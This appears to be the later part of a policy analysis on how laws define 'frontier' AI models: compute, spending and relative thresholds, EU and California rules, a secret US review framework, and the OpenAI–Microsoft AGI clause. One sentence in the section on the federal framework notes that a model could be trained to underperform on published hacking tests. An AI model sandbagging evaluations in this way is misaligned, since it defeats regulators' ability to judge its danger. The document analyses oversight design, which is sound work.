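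Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. They also note that a model trained on specialized data could be dangerous in one field but score poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover such models.

A relative line can also use compute. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator looks up the largest training run so far and, for the next three months, covers any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. In their forecasts, the number of covered models then stays fairly stable. But one company can move the line for everyone. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, the line is 10²⁶. If someone then trains a model with 10²⁸, the line rises to 10²⁷ at the next update, and a new model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ is exempt, although the old line would have covered it and it is no safer. The company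 that trained the largest model also exempts its own new mid-sized models this way. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

A regulator could use rankings instead. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. It uses a ranking rather than a percentile because percentiles depend on how many models outside the frontier are in the data. A law covering the top 5% of 200 models, for example, would cover ten. If developers then released another 200 tiny models, it would cover twenty, even though the largest models had not changed.

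### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law target large developers instead of particular models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming. It almost certainly used too little compute to fall under SB 1047, but a rule based on a developer's spending would still cover OpenAI. Such a rule can also address dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might combine hundreds of small models into one system, or let a foreign government steal a powerful training method.

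Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. They could require a company to report regularly on any major new abilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or using. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where a bank's conduct can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. They add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

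A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, check whether companies are under common control. A sham split would also be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier. SB 53 already considers common control in its revenue test, which includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

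They have less to say about small companies with dangerous models. If only a few companies had such models, a second company-based regime might cover them. They would put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure if the models were widespread, and they admit they have no very good answer to how the law should treat the models themselves.

The $1 billion trigger is also less precise than it looks. Spending counts only if it goes towards models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks" with adaptability or reasoning comparable to typical human cognition. Companies would also have to decide how to split the cost of a shared data centre between research and serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a technical one. That seems right, but the American bank thresholds were also based on company size, and Congress still changed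 them after lobbying.

### A presumption that either side can challenge

The EU's AI Act allows exceptions to its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in both directions. Developers can argue to the European Commission that a model above the threshold should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below it under Article 51 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high-impact capabilities". It considers seven criteria, including the model's size, test results and number of users.

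The compute threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the European Commission has to act. A developer whose model is above the threshold has the extra duties if it does nothing, while a developer whose model is below it has them only if the Commission acts.

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that, on one reading of the Act, the compute threshold has to change as the most advanced models do. Until the Commission changes it, successful challenges can partly serve the same purpose by removing older models one at a time.

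The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, has a similar structure and a longer record. The Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" for a service if it is very large and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone browser had enough users. The Commission replied that Safari served the same purpose on every device, and cited Apple's own advertising slogan, "Same Safari. Different device." It treated Safari as one browser and designated Apple a gatekeeper for it.

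AI developers could make similar arguments. If a law counted users, a company that sells a model in three sizes, or releases a new version every month, could try to divide its users among several "models". As with Safari, someone would have to decide what counts as one product before the number would be useful.

The Commission has also used its other powers. In September 2023 it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser weren't important gateways despite their size, and five months later it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage. In April 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system, even though it didn't meet all the numerical tests. It had eleven times the required number of business users and close to 45 million other users, and that second number was rising. Changing the user threshold alone would not have produced all these results.

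Using this flexibility takes time and gives officials a lot of discretion. The iPad decision came almost eight months after the first designations, long enough for an AI developer to replace its best model. Each exemption could also be used to justify the next, as in Rizzo and Whitman's chain of comparisons, unless the Commission judges each new model by the Act's criteria and not by its similarity to the last exempt one.

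### Looking past the form

Tax lawyers would recognize Apple's argument about Safari, because they often have to decide whether a company's description of an arrangement matches what it actually did. Evelyn Gregory, the taxpayer in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), wanted to sell shares that her company owned. If the company had transferred them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. So she set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days after creating it, and took the shares as part of a supposed reorganization. She had followed the literal terms of the tax law, but the Supreme Court held that the reorganization was a sham because the new company had no business purpose.

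Congress wrote a version of this idea into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, from 2013, is more lenient, covering an arrangement only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action.

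An AI law could have a similar rule. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, transfers it to a subsidiary, and has the subsidiary train it with another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 may then treat neither company as a frontier developer, as in the earlier example of two companies training one model. A rule based on substance would treat them as one developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the Assembly committee's version of SB 1047, courts would have had to disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to avoid liability unreasonably. That provision was narrower because it affected who would pay after a violation, not which models the bill covered.

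Such rules work much less well when the regulated party has really changed what it does. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has used less compute, just as someone who works fewer hours to pay less tax has earned less. Nvidia designed the A800 to fit the export rules, but the chip's connection was in fact slower. A distilled model is also cheaper to run, so its developer has a commercial reason for making it. If a law tried to cover these cases, legality would have to depend on motive, and developers would find it hard to know in advance which designs were legal.

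### Lists of known cases

Under American chemicals law, a chemical is "new" if it is missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. A company must submit a new chemical for review before manufacturing it. The inventory leaves little room for argument about whether a chemical is new, and even a slightly altered version of a listed molecule counts as new and needs review.

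*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests a similar distinction between known and unknown models. A new model would be in the frontier category until regulators understood its abilities and risks, so the category would keep up with technology without a new numerical threshold every few years.

When a law bans items by listing them, anything missing from the list is legal. Drug makers exploited this by slightly changing the molecules of illegal drugs, so in 1986 Congress extended the ban to "substantially similar" substances intended for human consumption. This made the law harder to evade but much vaguer. If a law listed frontier models by name, a developer could evade it by releasing a modified model under a new name.

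Even the safer kind of list can fail, because a familiar item can be harmful. The chemical inventory began with about 60,000 substances already in use, including asbestos, and the agency did not have to review their safety first. Models are also harder to identify than chemicals, which have fixed structures. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and someone has to decide which updates make it a new model. If every update does, the regulator will be overwhelmed.

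SB 1047's June 2024 text shows how comparison with known cases could work. It let a developer exempt a model whose general capability was equal to or less than that of another exempt model. "Equal or less" is safer than "similar" because a chain of correct comparisons can never reach a more capable model. Small errors can still add up, however. If each new model were 2% more capable than the last but tests couldn't detect the difference, the tenth new model would be about 22% more capable than the original. The Assembly committee's amendments removed the exemption later that month.

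### Duties that rise gradually

A single line gives developers near it a strong reason to stay just below, as the bunching of French firms at 49 employees suggested. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, mentions the option of stricter requirements for larger models. Suppose a full set of duties costs $20 million a year and applies to every model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that cuts a planned run from 1.01 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ saves the whole $20 million. Now suppose the duties begin at 10²⁵ and increase steadily until they reach their full extent at 10²⁷:

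share of full duties = log₁₀(*C* / 10²⁵) / 2,

where *C* is training compute. The same cut now saves only about $87,000 a year.

Few duties can increase this smoothly. For example, a developer either reports a serious incident or doesn't. It is easier to vary how closely outsiders inspect a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and, soon, the second for the companies closest to the lead. The top two aren't feasible yet.

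A rule with several levels still needs a line between each level and the next, though less depends on each line. The levels also give lobbyists more places to seek small changes, and a modest cut to the duties at one level attracts less attention than the repeal of a whole set of duties. If compute is a poor guide to a model's danger, even a rule with twenty levels of compute will put many models at the wrong level.

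Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. On average, the experts mildly disagreed with the idea of a single compute threshold, rating it −0.53 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). But many were unsure whether there should be at least two levels, with 24% neither agreeing nor disagreeing and another 14% saying they didn't know.

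### Five models in 2029

To compare the designs, we can apply each one to the five imaginary models below. Suppose it is 2029, 10²⁶ operations cost $20 million, and the largest training run so far used 10²⁸.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of compute | What it can do | Developer's yearly AI research spending |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Large new model | 5 × 10²⁷ | $1 billion | Matches the best models | $5 billion |
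| Small distilled model | 5 × 10²⁴ | $1 million | The same as the large new model | $30 million |
| Model just under the limit | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | The same, if it computes for long enough per question | $3 billion |
| Old model from 2026 | 3 × 10²⁶ | $420 million | Far behind the best models | $2 billion |
| Speech model | 4 × 10²⁶ | $80 million | Only transcribes speech | $300 million |

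Suppose also that the law aims to cover the most capable general-purpose models. It should then cover the first three models and leave out the old model and the speech model. The next table shows which models each design covers. Designs that need a fixed compute limit use 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Design | Large new | Small distilled | Just under | Old | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute limit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
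| Limit or equal performance (SB 1047, May 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit and $100 million cost (SB 1047, final) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Better than all models in wide use for a year | Yes | Yes | Depends on the test | No | No |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presumption above the limit, with designation | Yes | If designated | If designated | Unless rebutted | Unless rebutted |
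| Limit with a substance rule | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| List of familiar models | Until reviewed | Until reviewed | Until reviewed | No | Until reviewed |
| Duties rising from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | 100% of duties | None | 50% | 74% | 80% |

The 12-month performance rule comes closest to the law's aim, though it could still miss the model just under the limit if testers didn't give it enough computation per question. The gradual scale reduces the jump in duties at 10²⁶ but gives the speech model heavier duties than a far more capable general-purpose one. If the aim were to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the old model might also belong in the law, and the May version of SB 1047 would suit that aim much better.

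The designs also differ in how they are likely to drift.

| Design | Drift it helps prevent | Drift it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| "Or" | Ageing as training becomes more efficient | Reinterpretation of "similar performance" |
| "And" | Ageing that brings in cheap models | Ageing that drops dangerous models as compute gets cheaper |
| Relative line | Ageing as training budgets grow | Avoidance through one giant run, if the line uses compute |
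| Company spending | Avoidance through model design | Avoidance through accounting, and rewriting of the dollar amount |
| Presumption and designation | Ageing and avoidance, if officials act | Reinterpretation through a series of exemptions |
| Substance rule | Avoidance on paper | Reinterpretation of what counts as a sham |
| List | Ageing, and avoidance through small changes | Reinterpretation of "new", and rewriting of the list |
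| Gradual duties | Avoidance near a line | Rewriting one level at a time |

Combining designs removes some of their weaknesses. A law could cover every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year, plus any other model that a regulator designates. It would automatically cover the large new model and the model just under the limit, and leave out the speech model. It would also cover the old model's developer, but the regulator could require little for a well-understood model.

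The small distilled model is the hardest case. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56), and nearly as strongly that it should be future-proof (1.47). These two goals conflict here because no rule that an inspector can check from compute logs or accounts would cover this model. Covering it depends on someone finding a $30 million company's model and testing it.

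## Who applies a definition and who may change it

Someone has to find the small distilled model, decide whether the law covers it and, if it doesn't, change the law. These are three separate powers, and even a well-designed threshold can drift if the regulated company holds all of them. Suppose a company must strengthen its safeguards for any model that scores 70% on a test of hacking skill.

- Whoever interprets the rule decides whether last week's update created a new model that needs testing.
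- Whoever measures decides which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, which could make the difference between 66% and 74%.
- Whoever amends the rule can raise 70% to 80%.

Any of these decisions could spare the same model, but only an amendment changes the published text.

| Threshold | Who interprets it | Who measures | Who amends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission, and finally the Court of Justice | The developer, subject to the Commission's checks | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
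| California, 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer at first, then the attorney general and the courts | The developer | The legislature |
| A company's capability threshold | The company | The company, sometimes with outside testers | The company |

### Updating a number by law

A legislature has the strongest claim to change its own threshold but is often too busy or divided to do so. An agency can act without winning a vote, but a US federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect and answer public comments, publish the final version and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives estimates for issuing a rule that range from six months to over four years. The Food and Drug Administration averages 3.5 years and the Department of Transportation 1.5. A White House office also reviews economically important rules, which typically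 takes several months, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ limit through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers in an existing law. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that to six. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 still used the original number.

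The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update three definitions, including "frontier model", but lawmakers decide whether to make the changes. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

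The department's instructions require it to keep "frontier model" aimed at models at the frontier, which may be a reason to raise the limit above 10²⁶ as more models pass that figure. The legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left them to future legislation.

The table shows how much training efficiency would rise during each process if it doubled every nine months, the rate used earlier.

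| Process | Time | Rise in training efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|
| EU objection period | 3–6 months | 1.3–1.6× |
| Fast American agency rule | 6 months | 1.6× |
| California, from recommendation to new law | About 12 months | 2.5× |
| Average Department of Transportation rule | 18 months | 4× |
| Average Food and Drug Administration rule | 42 months | 25× |

The European figure leaves out the time the Commission needs to draft a change, and the Californian figure assumes that lawmakers act on a January recommendation the same year. An agency that took 42 months to lower a compute limit would end up with a limit 25 times too high, unless it had based it on a forecast.

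Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or letting an agency take comments after a rule is in force. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 rule on AI chips. Another agency relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on farm produce, because it couldn't predict markets and weather a month ahead.

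Changing a limit quickly has its own risks. American presidents could raise the old supercomputer limits fairly quickly, and in 2002 one raised them based on a market forecast that proved premature. A comment period lets people who might lose from a change object before it happens. Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is still possible because those companies can afford to file the longest and most detailed comments.

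### *Loper Bright* and the power to define

Until 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

The ruling on small electric motors would be less secure today, because it rested on that deference and Congress hadn't explicitly told the Department of Energy to define the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a court would now compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose the one more faithful to the statute, unless it found that Congress had implicitly left the choice to the department.

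Congress can avoid this uncertainty by writing the power into the law. Van Arsdale and Frazier note, for example, that American pesticide law defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency "declares to be a pest". A company could still argue that a particular declaration was unreasonable, but it would struggle to argue that the agency lacked the authority to make one.

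An agency's ability to update a definition also depends on how much power Congress grants it. Suppose a federal law copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047 and covered any model likely to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an agency announced that 10²⁵ operations were now enough to reach that level, developers could sue, arguing that Congress never let it set a number. If the law let the agency update only the compute number, the agency couldn't respond to a breakthrough that made compute a poor guide to performance.

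A very broad grant of authority would be vulnerable in other ways. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance, and defining "frontier AI" could be such a question. Congress must also give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935, so this requirement is easy to meet for now, but some commentators expect it to become stricter. The safest grant would probably name the term and state its purpose, then let the agency choose how to measure it.

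In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that this is somewhat exaggerated, because Congress can still explicitly delegate authority to agencies. But it also predicts that agencies will regulate more cautiously where Congress hasn't done so, and a cautious agency may leave an outdated threshold unchanged.

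Lawmakers can also give a private body the power to amend a legal definition without quite meaning to. A federal regulation that borrows a technical standard has to name the version, so later revisions don't change the rule. Congress isn't bound by that restriction, and it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference work, including future versions. If a statute borrowed an AI benchmark in the same way, the benchmark's publisher could change the law by revising the benchmark.

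### A federal threshold that the public can't read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an order that gives officials all three powers over a threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

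The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order didn't define a covered frontier model. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review could miss dangerous models if the criteria were narrow or developers declined to take part.

The agencies finished the framework on time but didn't publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the contents, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but defines neither condition clearly. It excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download. That exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall an open model after release. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers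 and who has access to it as unknown.

It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concludes from these events that the government now licenses models in practice. Conner wrote that article too, so it isn't independent support for his Lawfare piece. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar view by June.

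Just Security argues that the order invokes no statute that could support mandatory licensing, so courts would quickly block an open attempt to impose it. Export controls come from a separate body of law, so the administration may get much of the effect of a licence without claiming the power to require one. A developer would then have no clear decision to challenge.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text of its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in the case.

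According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld all 60 pages it found, including the seven-page framework and the document that it said covered the legal authority for the review. Most of the other records were emails telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

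*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that large developers have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of a preview of them. The public also has less information about the models themselves. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing reports on their capabilities, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026).

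The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer could train a model to do badly on published hacking problems, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. The government could still publish the definition, the number of models it has designated and the date of any change without revealing any test questions. The process took about two months, while an ordinary rule might take years. But the public couldn't tell if officials raised the level to spare one company's model or lowered it to delay a rival's.

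### What SB 53 makes binding

SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds. A developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses these thresholds, and must follow that framework. If it doesn't, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the phrase. Raising a pass mark from 70% to 80% is surely material, but replacing one hacking test with a slightly harder one might not be.

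The 30-day period also appears to let a company change a threshold, release a model under the new one the next day and explain the change a month later. The company would have to publish a transparency report at release, with a summary of its risk assessments, so an attentive reader might notice that something had changed.

The law also lets companies help decide when they must produce such a report. It requires one for any "substantially modified" model, and the company's framework must describe how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company that compared each update only with the one before could let large changes build up without reporting them. The attorney general could still argue that the model had changed substantially, but would first have to learn of the changes.

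SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" resists drift better than some companies' own policies do. Under a marginal-risk clause in such a policy, a danger can seem smaller because a rival's model already poses it. The California Legislature excluded publicly accessible information from the definition only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival's careless release doesn't take the same danger out of the definition.

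Making frameworks binding may also lead companies to write vaguer ones. The attorney general could easily prove that a company had skipped a named test, but would struggle to prove that its testing wasn't "appropriate". The law's ban on misleading statements about compliance doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also helps companies whose frameworks can be read two ways, as OpenAI's could be for GPT-5.3-Codex.

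### Checks on a company that edits its own rules

A company can require its board to approve changes to its safety policy, as Anthropic did in version 2.2. This makes it harder for a team in a hurry to rewrite a threshold before a release. But directors rely heavily on what managers tell them, and they share the company's interest in releasing the model. They also may never hear that staff have started to read the existing text differently.

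Published redlines, which mark every deletion and addition, help outsiders more. Anthropic described its April changes both as minor and as partly substantive, and a redline would have let readers judge for themselves. OpenAI's reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex didn't change the text, so a redline would have shown nothing. A dated log of interpretations would cover such cases and give critics earlier decisions to cite, like those Cargill's lawyers had in the bump stock case.

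Fixing tests in advance limits the power to measure. Suppose a company has four tests, each of which recognizes a dangerous model 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If it names one test beforehand, it will miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If it runs all four and relies on whichever result is most reassuring, it will miss one with probability

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%.

Real tests tend to have the same errors, so the difference would be smaller, but choosing among them after seeing the results always helps the company. Companies do need to replace tests that become too easy as models improve, but they can name the replacement, and the score that counts, before testing the next model.

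Outside reviewers can check both the measurements and the interpretation of the text, though the company usually chooses them and decides what they see. So far METR's reviews of Anthropic seem to have affected the company's arguments more than its decisions. METR criticized the August Risk Report more mildly than the first one. But in November, four days after METR found it plausible that earlier models had crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the new model had not crossed it. Four days is a short time to reconsider, so the episode doesn't prove that review can't change a decision. Reviews would have more influence if a company had to respond to the reviewer before releasing a model, or had to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the reviewer couldn't rule it out.

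Another remedy is to interpret unclear text against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. If a framework had two reasonable readings, the company would have to follow the more protective one until it published an amendment. OpenAI could still have adopted its preferred reading for GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after publicly changing the text and explaining why.

The rule works best for ambiguous terms, which have distinct readings to choose between. With a vague phrase such as "long-range autonomy", someone still has to decide which models are doubtful enough to count. The rule might also lead companies to promise less, since any careless sentence could bind them to more than they meant. A regulator could limit that by requiring every framework to include certain thresholds, which SB 53 doesn't do.

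### The contract over "AGI"

OpenAI and Microsoft spent years trying to settle who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a vague term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their agreement through public statements. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding that it had done so, while Microsoft stood to gain from a delay.

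The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. But profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product with limited abilities, or build a far more capable one and charge little for it. The test also depended on what the systems were able to earn, so someone would still have had to forecast their profits.

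In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare that it had achieved AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a declaration of AGI, and the 2030 date limited how long a deadlock could last.

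In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged, but two months later they announced new terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this.

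Dates worked for OpenAI and Microsoft because the companies were dividing money and could settle on terms that didn't depend on the technology. A safety rule can't substitute a date for a dangerous ability, because the ability may arrive sooner. An expert panel is a more useful model, but a safety panel would also need the power to open a case itself. Under the 2025 terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, which OpenAI had a strong reason to do, whereas a developer has little reason to declare its own model dangerous.
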